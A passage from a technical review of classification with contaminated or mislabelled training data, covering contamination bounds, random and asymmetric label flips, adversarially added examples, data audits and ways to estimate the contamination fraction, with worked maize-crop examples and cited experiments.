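R(f̂) − R* ≤ [R(f₀) − R*] + (ε + 2ξ)/(1−ε).

The first bracket is the error from the class being too limited. More data doesn't shrink it, and a richer class reduces it but increases ξ.

Suppose greenness readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reading determines the crop exactly, and the correct label changes at ten places along the scale. Each classifier in the class divides the scale into the same K equal cells and gives each cell one label, so the class contains 2^K classifiers. The best of them errs only in cells where the correct label changes. There it uses the better of the two labels, which is wrong on at most half the cell, so its clean risk is at most 10/(2K). The table gives the resulting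 limits on clean risk for ε = 5% and 95% confidence.

| Cells, K | Error because the class is too poor, at most | Full limit with 10,000 examples | Full limit with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 36.5% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 45.1% | 9.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 93.0% | 14.1% |

Of these choices, 100 cells is best for 10,000 examples and 500 for a million. A learner that adds cells at a suitable pace as its sample grows is universally consistent, like the grid rule that follows from Stone's theorem. But the second column assumes that the label changes ten times, which the user would have to know beforehand. If the label might change a thousand times, or a million, the values in that column are unknown, and the theorem of Devroye and colleagues applies again. The user can always calculate ξ, but any value for the error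 due to the class rests on an assumption about the clean data.

### Domain adaptation at a finite sample size

The domain-adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues, whose large-sample limit Yan and colleagues compare with their own, already includes a term for the sample size. As Yan and colleagues quote it, the bound covers every classifier in a class of VC dimension d at once. With probability at least 1−δ, a classifier's risk on the distribution where it will be used exceeds its risk on the training distribution by at most

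½d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′] + λ.

Here d̂ measures how easily classifiers built from the class can tell the two sets of inputs apart, and it is estimated from m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. λ is the same lowest sum of two risks as in the large-sample limit.

The middle term is large. A class of 1,000 classifiers has a VC dimension of at most 9, because labelling ten inputs in every possible way takes 1,024 classifiers. With d = 9, 95% confidence and natural logarithms, the term is 54 percentage points for 10,000 unlabelled inputs and 6.5 points for a million. The corresponding term in the mixture bound, 2ξ/(1−ε), is 4.8 and 0.5 points at the same sample sizes.

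Yan and colleagues concentrate on large samples. They plotted both limits for data from two overlapping normal distributions with Cauchy contamination, and found that the domain-adaptation limit quickly approached 50%. The comparison favoured that limit, because they could not easily compute λ and used a smaller number in its place. They also object that the domain-adaptation bound requires a finite VC dimension, which excludes support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, the one-nearest-neighbour rule and decision trees of unlimited size. Devroye and Lugosi's result weakens this objection, because it means that no useful distribution-free guarantee at a given n can cover such rich classes. Yan and colleagues' bound therefore covers them only as n goes to infinity.

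The domain-adaptation bound also has the advantage, which Yan and colleagues do not discuss, of not assuming that any of the training data are clean. Rounding every greenness reading makes the mixture bound infinite but barely changes what simple threshold rules can tell apart, so d̂ and λ can both be small. But the user needs a sample of clean inputs, which can be unlabelled, and has to assume that λ is small, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

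### Extra examples with correct labels

Adding correctly labelled examples does no harm in the limit of infinite data. Suppose the clean label is a fixed function of the input and every example from the contaminating distribution H is also labelled correctly. The true rule then makes no errors on the mixture. Since clean data make up a share 1−ε of the mixture, any classifier f with risk R̃(f) on the mixture has a clean risk of at most R̃(f)/(1−ε). A consistent learner brings R̃(f) to zero, and the clean risk goes to zero with it, so these examples can do harm only at a finite sample size.

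Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) found in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* that the damage can be severe. In their model, an adversary looks at n clean examples and then adds as many others as it likes, all with correct labels. The learner receives all the examples in random order and must do well on new clean data. Part of their motivation is that practitioners curating data choose more examples after a preliminary analysis of those they have.

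Every classifier that fits the whole dataset also fits the n clean examples in it, so ERM keeps its usual guarantee for n clean examples here, however many the adversary adds. For a class that contains the true rule, the error is of order d·log(n/d)/n. If the adversary doubles the size of the dataset, ε is one half and the general contamination bound rises to 100%, but the guarantee for ERM stays the same.

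The one-inclusion graph algorithm does not withstand contamination. On clean data, its average error is at most about d/n, which is better than the guarantee for ERM by a logarithmic factor. To label a new input, it lists every way the rules in the class can label the training inputs and the new input. It links two of these labelings if they differ at exactly one input, and directs the links so that the largest number leaving any labeling is as small as possible. If two labelings match the training labels, they differ only at the new input, so a link joins them, and the algorithm predicts the new input's label from the labeling that the link points to.

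Larsen and colleagues show that it can fail, using a class of VC dimension 1. There are 2n ordinary inputs, all equally common, and each has a partner that never occurs in clean data. The true rule assigns label 0 to every input. Each of the other rules assigns 1 to one ordinary input and its partner, and 0 to everything else.

- **Without the adversary.** Every ordinary input in the sample gives rise to a link between the all-zero labeling and the labeling with a single 1 at that input, and so does the new input. At most one of these many links may point away from the truth. With n = 1,000, the algorithm errs on fewer than one in a thousand new inputs.
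- **With the adversary.** For every input in the sample, the adversary adds the partner, correctly labelled 0. The rule for a sampled input now differs from the all-zero labeling at two places, so its link disappears. Only the link for the new input is left, and a version of the algorithm that breaks ties at random points it the wrong way half the time. At least half of new inputs are not in the sample, so the error is at least 25% at every n.

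Other methods that beat ERM's guarantee on clean data train ERM on several parts of the sample and take a majority vote. They work because independent parts rarely lead to the same mistake. The adversary adds a few copies of one input that steers ERM towards a particular wrong rule. More than half of the parts are then likely to contain a copy. About six copies are enough against a vote of three classifiers, each trained on a third of the data. The error rises only back to the order of ERM's guarantee.

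The harm depends on the adversary seeing the clean sample first. If the adversary must choose the additions beforehand, the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its error at or below d/(n+1), however many examples are added. Mixture contamination meets this condition because the draws from H are independent of the clean examples.

Larsen and colleagues do not know whether any learner can reach an error of order d/n when the adversary sees the sample. For some problems with many labels, where ERM's guarantee fails even on clean data, they also leave open whether any learner's error would go to zero.

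## Why are measured losses usually smaller than the bound?

The bound of ε/(1−ε) must hold even for the most damaging contaminating distribution H. With enough training data, corrupt examples reduce accuracy only at inputs where they change the majority label, and random errors seldom do that. When the errors are random, most of the measured loss comes from small samples or from the choice of learner.

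### The experiments of Yan and colleagues

Yan and colleagues trained SVMs on contaminated data and tested them on clean data. They used three synthetic datasets, ten datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and a simulated satellite image of cropland. On the synthetic and repository data, they varied ε from 1% to 10%, averaged the loss over 100 random contaminations, and contaminated the data in five ways:

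- flipping the labels of randomly selected examples from all classes;
- flipping labels within one class only;
- giving examples the feature values of other examples;
- replacing feature values with draws from a normal distribution;
- replacing them with draws from a Cauchy distribution.

They plotted the losses next to the bound and called the bound "fairly tight", but the losses they give as numbers are well below it.

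In the cropland image, each pixel belongs to one of five land uses and has ten vegetation readings from different dates. Yan and colleagues made two misaligned versions of it, with roughly 3% and 4% contamination. The SVM's accuracy was 98.02% when trained on the original image, 98.01% at 3% and 97.99% at 4%. The loss at 4% was 0.03 percentage points, while the bound is 4.2.

They also collected published results for AdaBoost on nine datasets, with 5% of the training labels flipped at random. At ε = 5%, the bound is 5.3 points.

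| Dataset | Error with original labels | Error with 5% of labels flipped | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 22.00% | 22.35% | 0.35 | 7% |
| Ecoli | 14.80% | 15.91% | 1.11 | 21% |
| Breast cancer | 3.20% | 4.58% | 1.38 | 26% |
| Ionosphere | 6.40% | 8.17% | 1.77 | 34% |
| Diabetes | 26.60% | 28.41% | 1.81 | 34% |
| Soybean | 7.57% | 9.61% | 2.04 | 39% |
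| Votes | 4.80% | 7.14% | 2.34 | 44% |
| Sonar | 15.60% | 17.96% | 2.36 | 45% |
| Liver | 30.70% | 33.86% | 3.16 | 60% |

The average loss is 1.8 points, about a third of the bound. Even the 60% on the liver data is weak evidence that the bound is tight, because random flips cause no loss in the limit that the bound describes.

### Why random flips do so little

Suppose an annotator flips each label with probability ρ, regardless of the input or the true label. An example at x then carries label 1 with probability p̃(x) = (1−ρ)p(x) + ρ[1−p(x)], which rearranges to

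p̃(x) − ½ = (1−2ρ)[p(x) − ½].

If ρ is below one half, p̃(x) is always on the same side of one half as p(x). In the maize example with 30% of labels flipped, the probability of maize changes from 0.1 to 0.34 at low readings, from 0.6 to 0.54 at medium readings and from 0.9 to 0.66 at high readings. The majority label stays the same at all three, so the mixture and the clean data have the same Bayes rule.

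The same calculation applies to the risk of any classifier f. Diochnos credits the result to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird:

R̃(f) = ρ + (1−2ρ)R(f).

Flips raise every classifier's measured error and bring the errors closer together, but they don't change how the classifiers rank. Subtracting the formula for f* gives R̃(f) − R̃* = (1−2ρ)[R(f) − R*]. Therefore, if a learner's excess risk on the flipped data goes to zero, so does its excess risk on clean data.

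The contamination bound is far above this limit of zero because the direct derivation allows the difference R_H(f*) − R_H(f) in the exact equality to be as large as 1. Here the learner ends up with f* itself, so the difference is 0.

Random flips slow learning. They shrink the gaps between classifiers' error rates by a factor of 1−2ρ, so a learner needs about 1/(1−2ρ)² times as many examples to tell the classifiers apart.

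| Flip rate ρ | Contamination bound | Loss with unlimited data | Examples needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 points | 0 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 11.1 points | 0 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 25 points | 0 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 42.9 points | 0 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 66.7 points | 0 | 25 times |

The AdaBoost losses therefore come from small samples and the learner's sensitivity to mislabelled examples. The glass dataset, for instance, has only 214 examples.

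Three of the other forms of contamination that Yan and colleagues tried are also harmless in the limit if the classes are equally common. The replaced feature values carry no information about the label, so the corrupt examples at any input divide evenly between two equally common classes. This reduces the majority class's share at that input, but it remains the majority. The classes are equally common in the synthetic data that Yan and colleagues drew from two normal distributions, so four of their five forms of contamination cause no loss there in the limit.

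If the classes are unequal in size, pairing some labels with the wrong features has a small effect. Suppose label 1 makes up 10% of the data and 10% of examples receive another example's features. The learned rule then assigns label 1 only where p(x), the probability of label 1 given features x in clean data, exceeds 0.544 instead of 0.5.

### Few inputs are close enough to call

Even errors that always favour the wrong label do limited damage if they are spread evenly across inputs. If corrupt and clean examples have the same distribution of inputs, the condition for a label to flip in the proof by Yan and colleagues is that the clean majority's lead, |2p(x) − 1|, is at most ε/(1−ε). With ε = 5%, only inputs where p(x) lies between 0.474 and 0.526 can change label, and each change lowers accuracy at that input by at most 5.3 points. The total loss is therefore at most 5.3 points multiplied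 by the share of inputs in this range. If 10% of inputs fall in it, the loss is at most about half a point.

In the maize example, no reading is that uncertain. Even if every corrupt label is "other crop", corruption spread evenly over all pixels can't overturn the majority at medium readings until ε reaches 16.7%. An attacker who concentrates on those readings can do it at 3.85%.

This explains most of the cropland result. The SVM was wrong on 1.98% of pixels, so the Bayes risk is at most about 1.98%. With ε = 4%, a pixel can change its label only if its two likeliest labels are within 4.2 points of each other, and even the best classifier is wrong on at least 47.9% of such pixels. Such pixels can therefore make up at most 4.1% of the image, or the Bayes risk would exceed 1.98%. The largest possible loss is 4.1% of 4.2 points, or 0.17 points.

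This calculation assumes that the misaligned pixels have roughly the same readings as the rest. That is plausible because the classifier uses a pixel's readings but not its position, so an edge pixel looks much like any other pixel of the same crop. Yan and colleagues attribute the small loss to the fields being much larger than a pixel. They expect a larger loss if a pixel is nearly as large as the objects on the ground.

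### Learners that random flips mislead

Random flips preserve the order of classifiers by error rate, but not every learner chooses by error rate. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two classes of points in the plane that follow normal distributions centred two units apart. Class 0 makes up 90% of the data and class 1 makes up 10%. The Bayes risk is 7.0%. They flipped 30% of the training labels and compared three learners:

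- nearest-neighbour voting;
- an SVM;
- linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which estimates each class's average and a common spread, then computes a straight boundary from them.

With clean labels, all three classifiers did well, and LDA did especially well because its assumptions are exactly true here. With flipped labels, nearest-neighbour voting and the SVM approached the Bayes risk as the sample grew, but LDA did not.

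Of 1,000 training examples, 900 belong to class 0 and 100 to class 1. After some labels are flipped, 340 examples carry label 1, but 270 of them belong to class 0, so LDA estimates the average of class 1 mostly from class 0 examples.

Cannings and colleagues derive a formula for the risk that LDA approaches, which is 8.6% with these settings. The boundary has the right direction but is in the wrong place, so LDA detects about 16% of class 1, compared with 46% for the Bayes rule. They prove that for any flip rate between 0 and one half and any unequal class sizes, the boundary is in the right place at exactly one distance between the classes. If the classes are equally common, it is in the right place at every distance.

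An empirical risk minimiser that chose from the same straight boundaries would recover, because it counts errors, whereas AdaBoost and SVMs minimise a convex loss. *Classification with asymmetric label noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work showing that boosting and other methods based on convex losses can fail to tolerate label noise. This is compatible with the consistency theorems for these methods, which need a class rich enough to approximate any rule. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) proposes a form of boosting whose error is unaffected by uniform, symmetric label flips if the sample is large enough. Its guarantee weakens when the flip rate varies between inputs or between labels.

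### When the flip rate depends on the input

Annotators make more mistakes on difficult examples, but this does no harm in the limit if the two labels are equally likely to be flipped at each input. The formula for p̃(x) still holds when the flip rate ρ(x) varies with x, so the majority label stays the same wherever ρ(x) is below one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) conclude in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for such noise, minimising the risk on the noisy data is consistent for the clean data.

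For example, suppose annotators mislabel 5% of sharp photographs and 45% of blurred ones. A consistent learner still approaches the Bayes risk, although the contamination bound for ε = 45% allows a loss of 82 percentage points. The learner improves slowly on the blurred photographs because mislabeling shrinks the majority label's lead there to a tenth of its original size.

Cannings and colleagues give a general condition that also covers flip rates that differ between the labels. Let ρ₁(x) be the probability that an example at x with true label 1 is mislabelled, and ρ₀(x) the same for true label 0. If ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) is below 1, the majority label survives when

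[ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)] / {[2p(x) − 1][1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)]} < 1.

The difference between the two flip rates has to be small compared with the clean majority's lead. Suppose that this ratio never exceeds some a* below 1 and that the average of the two rates never exceeds some ρ* below one half. Then every classifier satisfies

R(f) − R* ≤ [R̃(f) − R̃*] / [(1−2ρ*)(1−a*)].

With flip rates of 20% for label 1 and 10% for label 0, ρ* is 15%. If p(x) is never between 0.25 and 0.75, a* is 0.1/(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.286 and the constant is 2. The clean excess risk is then at most twice the excess risk on the noisy data, so it approaches zero as the amount of data grows. If some inputs have p(x) between 0.5 and 0.571, the condition fails and the learned rule gives those inputs the wrong label.

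Label errors can even make a classifier more accurate. Cannings and colleagues consider annotators who are more likely to mislabel an example the more it looks like the other class. Suppose an input has p(x) = 0.6, and annotators mislabel 13% of its examples with true label 0 but only 7% of those with true label 1. The share of its examples labelled 1 rises from 60% to 61%, which makes the majority label slightly easier to find. For nearest-neighbour voting with five features, Cannings and colleagues calculate that noise of this kind reduces the excess risk slightly, by about 8%, in large samples. A contamination bound does not distinguish these errors from an attacker's.

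### When errors fall on one class

Random errors do lasting damage when they favour one label. Suppose annotators miss 40% of the maize pixels and record them as other crops, but never make the opposite mistake. Then p̃(x) = 0.6p(x), so a learner that fits these data will label a pixel as maize only if 0.6p(x) exceeds 0.5, which requires the true chance of maize to be above 83% instead of 50%.

In the maize example, the learner would get medium readings wrong because their chance of being maize is only 0.6, but it would still get high readings right because their chance is 0.9. The loss is 4 points. If the annotators missed more than 44% of the maize, the learner would get high readings wrong too, and the loss would be 28 points.

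| Share of label 1 examples recorded as 0 | Chance of label 1 needed for the learner to assign it | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 55.6% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 62.5% | 25 points |
| 40% | 83.3% | 66.7 points |

The last column is the contamination bound with ε equal to the share of missed labels. The loss comes close to this bound if p(x) is just below the new threshold at every input, because the learner then assigns label 0 everywhere. For example, if p(x) = 0.83 everywhere and annotators miss 40% of label 1, the clean risk rises from 17% to 83%. Ordinary carelessness can therefore increase the loss as much as the adversary does in the tight example, but only if almost all inputs fall in the range that the errors affect.

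Errors confined to one class also correspond to a larger ε than the share of altered rows. If annotators miss a fraction q of the examples with label 1, the result is the same as mixture contamination with ε = q, where H draws clean inputs and labels them all 0. Some of the examples from H already had label 0 and do not change. If the two classes are equally common and annotators miss 10% of one, only 5% of rows are wrong, but ε is 10% and the bound is 11.1 points. If the affected class is a tenth of the data and 5% of all rows are wrong, half of its labels are missing, so ε is 50% and the mixture bound is 100%. The 2ε limit for replacement contamination, with ε = 5%, gives 10 points.

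If Yan and colleagues' ε is the share of all rows that were altered, the curve ε/(1−ε) is too low for their experiments that flipped labels within one class. A measured loss close to that curve would then not be evidence that the bound is tight.

#### Why more data does not help

Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, show that any learner that is consistent for the noisy data is inconsistent for the clean data if the noisy and clean Bayes rules disagree on a noticeable share of inputs, because it cannot converge to both. Standard nearest-neighbour voting, for example, fails when flip rates are unequal.

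If the flip rates are known, correcting for them is easy. In the example with 40% of maize missed, the learner assigns label 1 wherever p̃(x) exceeds 0.3. Reeve and Kabán study a method that estimates the rates from the data. If some inputs are certain to have label 1 and others label 0, the largest value of p̃(x) is 1−ρ₁ and the smallest is ρ₀. Under further conditions on how smoothly p(x) varies, the corrected nearest-neighbour rule learns about as fast as it would from clean labels.

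Blanchard and colleagues encountered the problem in nuclear safeguards. Neutron detectors also register gamma rays, and neutron sources emit both. Physicists can collect a nearly pure sample of gamma rays, but up to about half of a "neutron" sample may be gamma rays.

An optimal classifier compares how common a signal is among neutrons with how common it is among gamma rays. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one particle in ten is a neutron in actual use. The classifier should then label a particle a neutron if its signal is more than 9 times as common among neutrons as among gamma rays. Suppose also that 40% of the neutron sample is gamma rays and 2% of the gamma sample is neutrons. The formula of Blanchard and colleagues then gives a matching threshold of 5 for the contaminated samples. A user who treats the samples as clean and keeps the threshold at 9 will in effect require a true ratio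 of about 20, and will miss many neutrons.

If the two classes are equally common in use, the correct threshold is 1 for both clean and contaminated samples. For the same reason, unequal flip rates do not mislead a learner that minimises the balanced error (the average of the error rates on the two classes), provided the flip rates do not depend on the input. The balanced error differs from the overall error rate, so this solves the problem only for users who care about both classes equally. Blanchard and Scott (2014), in *Decontamination of Mutually Contaminated Models*, extend the analysis to more than two classes and point out that training a conventional classifier directly on such data generally gives a biased result that more data does not correct.

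### Ignoring the noise

In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that when the noise depends on both the input and the true label, the worst-case loss of any learner is at least proportional to the noise level, and that plain ERM matches this dependence.

Zhu and colleagues refined the result with their measure of relative signal strength. If the noise destroys the signal on a share s of inputs, no learner can guarantee a loss below (K−1)s/K with K possible labels, which is 0.5s for two labels and 0.9s for ten. In the same setting, ERM that ignores the noise loses at most s in the limit. A more elaborate method therefore has little room to improve the worst case unless it uses extra knowledge about the noise.

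They also showed that the only noise that is harmless for every clean distribution is symmetric noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely, with fewer than (K−1)/K of the labels wrong, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, ERM can in principle reach the Bayes risk even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong. If the clean label is a fixed function of the input, the true label only has to remain the most common one at each input.

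Large neural networks are an awkward case because they can memorise wrong labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained a whole image network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased. They then used a network already trained without the noisy labels to extract features from each image, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels.

They tested this method on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten categories, labelled by people. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. The contamination bound for ε = 40% allows a loss of 67 points, but the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy, close to the 96.3% of the best specialised method. On CIFAR-100N, which has a hundred categories, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best competing method. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the human errors in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N change the best label on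 at most about 4% of images.

#### Later results

Fitting only a linear classifier still requires tuning. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear classifiers on features from three image networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and random flips. They compared the default strength of the complexity penalty with a strength chosen on 1,000 held-out clean images.

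| Network that supplies the features | Accuracy with clean labels | 20% flipped, default | 20% flipped, tuned | 40% flipped, default | 40% flipped, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 73.6% | 80.6% | 64.0% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% | 60.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8% | 68.3% | 87.4% | 49.0% | 85.9% |

With EfficientNet features and 20% of labels flipped, the default classifier lost 20.5 points, not far below the bound of 25. Tuning reduced the loss to 1.4 points, so nearly all of the original loss came from overfitting. EfficientNet produces 1,280 features per image, while the other two networks produce 512, and the extra features give a linear classifier more ways to fit wrong labels.

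Users often lack clean images for validation. If labels flip at a single rate, noisy validation data can replace clean data, as Cannings and colleagues note, because the noise does not change which setting has the lowest expected error. Zhu and colleagues chose their settings on noisy labels. If the flip rate varies, the setting that looks best on noisy data may not be best on clean data.

The advice to ignore the noise also depends on what the user measures. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) studied 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic categories, which range in size from 239 to 12,875 images. They used features from DINOv2, the same family of networks that gave Zhu and colleagues their best results. They weighted the training loss to give rare categories more influence and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the eight categories.

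With 10% of labels flipped at random, ordinary training lost 10.1 points of balanced accuracy, and with 40% it lost 23.0. The theory of random flips allows these losses because it concerns the overall error rate, not balanced accuracy. If 40% of labels flip and each wrong label is equally likely, about 740 images from the largest category get the smallest category's label, while only about 140 images from the smallest category keep it. Giving rare labels more weight in the loss then also gives more weight to these mislabelled images.

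In this setting, methods designed for noisy labels helped, but which one helped most depended on the type of noise. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, ELR, which holds the network to its early predictions, reached 55.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 45.4% for ordinary training. When the 40% of flips went to similar-looking diagnoses, as a doctor's mistakes might, ELR scored 53.3% and ordinary training 53.6%. Co-Teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, scored 50.5% under random flips but 35.1% under the lookalike flips. It treats examples with a small training loss as correctly labelled, but Li and Wang found that the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples overlapped by 53% to 61%.

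## What can be concluded when the contamination fraction is unknown or the test data are contaminated too?

The contamination bound requires a value of ε to limit the loss. An upper limit on ε is enough, because ε/(1−ε) rises with ε, but the contaminated data alone cannot provide that limit.

### Why the data do not reveal ε

Any distribution G̃ fits the formula G̃ = (1−ε)G + εH with ε = 0 if G equals G̃, and with ε = 50% if G and H both equal G̃. In the attacked maize data, 24% of pixels have medium readings, and 47.5% of those are maize. A region where these are the true proportions would produce the same data without an attacker. The best label for medium readings depends on whether there was an attack, and no number of further examples from G̃ can show whether there was one.

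Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, analyse the problem for economic statistics. Without prior information about the errors, the observed distribution does not restrict the clean one. Even someone who knows an upper limit on the error rate cannot rule out that the data are clean. They argue that robust statistics always relies on such a limit, usually without stating it. The limit has to come from checking examples or from an assumption about how the errors arise.

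### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the contamination fraction is to have someone check a random sample of the training examples. Suppose 6 of 300 are bad. The observed rate is 2%, but a sample this small can easily underestimate the true rate. The 95% upper limit is 3.9%, the fraction at which 6 or fewer bad examples would turn up only 5% of the time. The contamination bound is then 4.1 percentage points.

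| Examples checked | Bad examples found | 95% upper limit on ε | Contamination bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 300 | 6 | 3.9% | 4.1 points |
| 3,000 | 60 | 2.5% | 2.5 points |

Showing that ε is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a single bad example.

This calculation needs a random sample, but many audits instead check the examples most likely to be wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured". OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the programming tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the full set. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests, so at least 16.4% of the full set is flawed.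 The audit gives no upper limit because it did not cover the other tasks.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much selection matters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Of its 50,000 validation images, 11.1% have a wrong label, compared with 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong.

An auditor who selects suspicious examples can still estimate the overall contamination rate by also sampling the rest. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical indicator to flag suspicious test items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. If a similar indicator flagged 5% of a dataset and these rates held, the overall rate of bad items would be 0.05 × 81% + 0.95 × 3% = 6.9%, and about two fifths of the bad items would be unflagged.

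Auditors also make mistakes. Guo compared two complete relabellings of the ImageNet images. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of images according to one and 15.7% according to the other, which gives contamination bounds of 12.5 and 18.6 points. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. If the auditor of the 300 examples catches only two thirds of the bad ones, the upper limit rises from 3.9% to 5.9%.

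The share of bad examples can also be smaller than the ε in the mixture formula, for instance when all the mistakes fall on one class. A user who does not know how the mistakes are spread can use the replacement limit of 2ε, which holds for any pattern and gives 7.8 points instead of 4.1.

#### What an audit misses

Suppose the attacker in the maize example adds 50 genuine pixels of other crops with medium readings instead of planting false labels. The training data have the same distribution as before, and the loss is still 4 points. An auditor who visits every field will find that all the labels are correct, and after 300 checks will conclude that ε is at most 1.0%, although it is 5%. The harm comes from how many of these pixels the attacker chose to add, which cannot be detected by checking examples one at a time.

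A fair sample of clean inputs, even without labels, would give a lower limit on ε. Low readings make up 50% of clean pixels but only 47.5% of the training data. Clean examples can therefore make up at most 47.5/50 = 95% of the training data, so ε is at least 5%. That is enough to detect the attack, but an attacker who adds some examples of every kind can keep this limit well below the true ε. A reliable record of where each example came from would give an upper limit, the share of examples from untrusted sources.

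### Estimating ε under assumptions

When two classes are mixed into each other, as in Blanchard and colleagues' samples of neutrons and gamma rays, researchers can estimate the amount of contamination from the data if two conditions hold. The contaminated shares of the two samples must add up to less than 100%, and neither class's clean distribution can be partly made up of the other's. Blanchard and colleagues call the second condition mutual irreducibility. Blanchard and Scott explain that it holds if every class has some examples that could not come from another class.

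Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that 40% of the neutron sample is gamma rays and 2% of the gamma sample is neutrons. A signal that only gamma rays produce is 0.40/0.98 = 0.408 times as common in the neutron sample as in the gamma sample. A signal that only neutrons produce is 0.02/0.60 = 0.033 times as common in the gamma sample as in the neutron sample. These two ratios determine the two contamination shares. The estimator finds the signals with the smallest ratios, so nobody has to know in advance which signals only one particle produces.

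If a tenth of real neutrons gave exactly the same signals as gamma rays, the irreducibility assumption would be false. The method would count those neutrons as contamination and report 46% instead of 40%. Blanchard and colleagues prove that their solution has the largest total contamination compatible with the two samples. If irreducibility fails, the total is therefore too high, which is the safe direction for a contamination bound.

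The estimator also tends to overestimate at finite sample sizes, by an unknown amount, because no estimator converges at a fixed speed for all distributions. The method requires a sample from each class, however contaminated, so it does not apply to an arbitrary H, from which the user has no sample.

#### Random flips

If an annotator flips labels at random and the clean label is a fixed function of the input, the true rule disagrees with the noisy labels at exactly the flip rate, and every other rule disagrees more often. Diochnos presents a procedure by Angluin and Laird that uses this fact to find an upper limit on the flip rate. It tries 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, and accepts the first limit that exceeds the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate classifiers by a safety margin. For 1,000 classifiers and 95% confidence, the first round needs 362 examples and accepts 25% if some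 classifier disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of the labels.

This limit is crude, since it is never below 25%, but it is only used to determine how much training data the learner needs. The uniform convergence argument from the finite-sample bound gives a tighter limit. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 classifiers, a lowest disagreement rate of 5% implies a flip rate of at most 7.3%. If the class does not contain the true rule, or the labels are partly random, the estimate is too high, which is again the safe kind of error.

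With other kinds of corruption, the lowest disagreement rate can be far below ε. If an attacker plants false labels only at inputs that never occur in the clean data, a rich enough class contains a classifier that fits both the clean and the planted data, so the lowest disagreement rate is zero whatever the value of ε.

#### Boundary pixels

Yan and colleagues leave the estimation of ε to future work but suggest two shortcuts for misaligned satellite images. Both assume that the affected pixels are roughly those on the boundaries between fields. One is to sample 100 to 200 pixels and count by eye how many lie on a boundary. The other is to apply a classifier trained on the contaminated image and count a pixel as a boundary pixel if at least two pixels in the 3×3 patch around it have a different label from the rest.

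The first shortcut is imprecise for small samples. If 8 of 200 pixels lie on a boundary, the estimate is 4%, but the 95% upper limit is 7.1%. The approach also assumes that misalignment leaves the proportion of boundary pixels roughly unchanged and affects a strip about one pixel wide. A shift of several pixels would affect a wider strip.

### Testing on contaminated data

Often the test data come from the same contaminated source as the training data. The measured error then estimates the mixture risk R̃(f), not the clean risk R(f). The identity R̃(f) = (1−ε)R(f) + εR_H(f) still limits the clean risk, because R_H(f) must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 and then to 0 gives

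(R̃(f) − ε)/(1−ε) ≤ R(f) ≤ R̃(f)/(1−ε).

With a measured error of 8% and ε = 5%, the clean risk is between 3.2% and 8.4%. Horowitz and Manski derive this interval for the probability of any event and prove that it cannot be narrowed without further information. If 5% is only an upper limit on ε, the interval still holds, since a smaller ε gives a narrower interval inside it.

In the maize example, the clean Bayes rule is at the lower end, (20.2 − 5)/0.95 = 16%, and the rule learned from the attacked data is at the upper end, 19.0/0.95 = 20%. A classifier that has fitted the contamination tends to be near the upper end.

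The upper end is useful because it is so close to the measured error, and it requires neither consistency nor knowledge of the Bayes risk. A classifier with a measured error of 2% has a clean risk of at most 2.1% when ε = 5%, although the contamination bound alone would allow a loss of 5.3 percentage points. Horowitz and Manski make the same point about robust statistics, which guards against every outcome that errors could produce, including some that the observed data rule out.

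The interval is wider if an adversary replaced test examples of its choice, because the clean risk can then differ from the measured error by up to ε in either direction. With ε = 5%, a measured error of 8% is consistent with a clean risk of 3% to 13%. Sampling error also widens the interval. With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at 1.4 points with 95% confidence, which widens the mixture interval from 3.2–8.4% to 1.7–9.9%.

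### Which of two classifiers is better?

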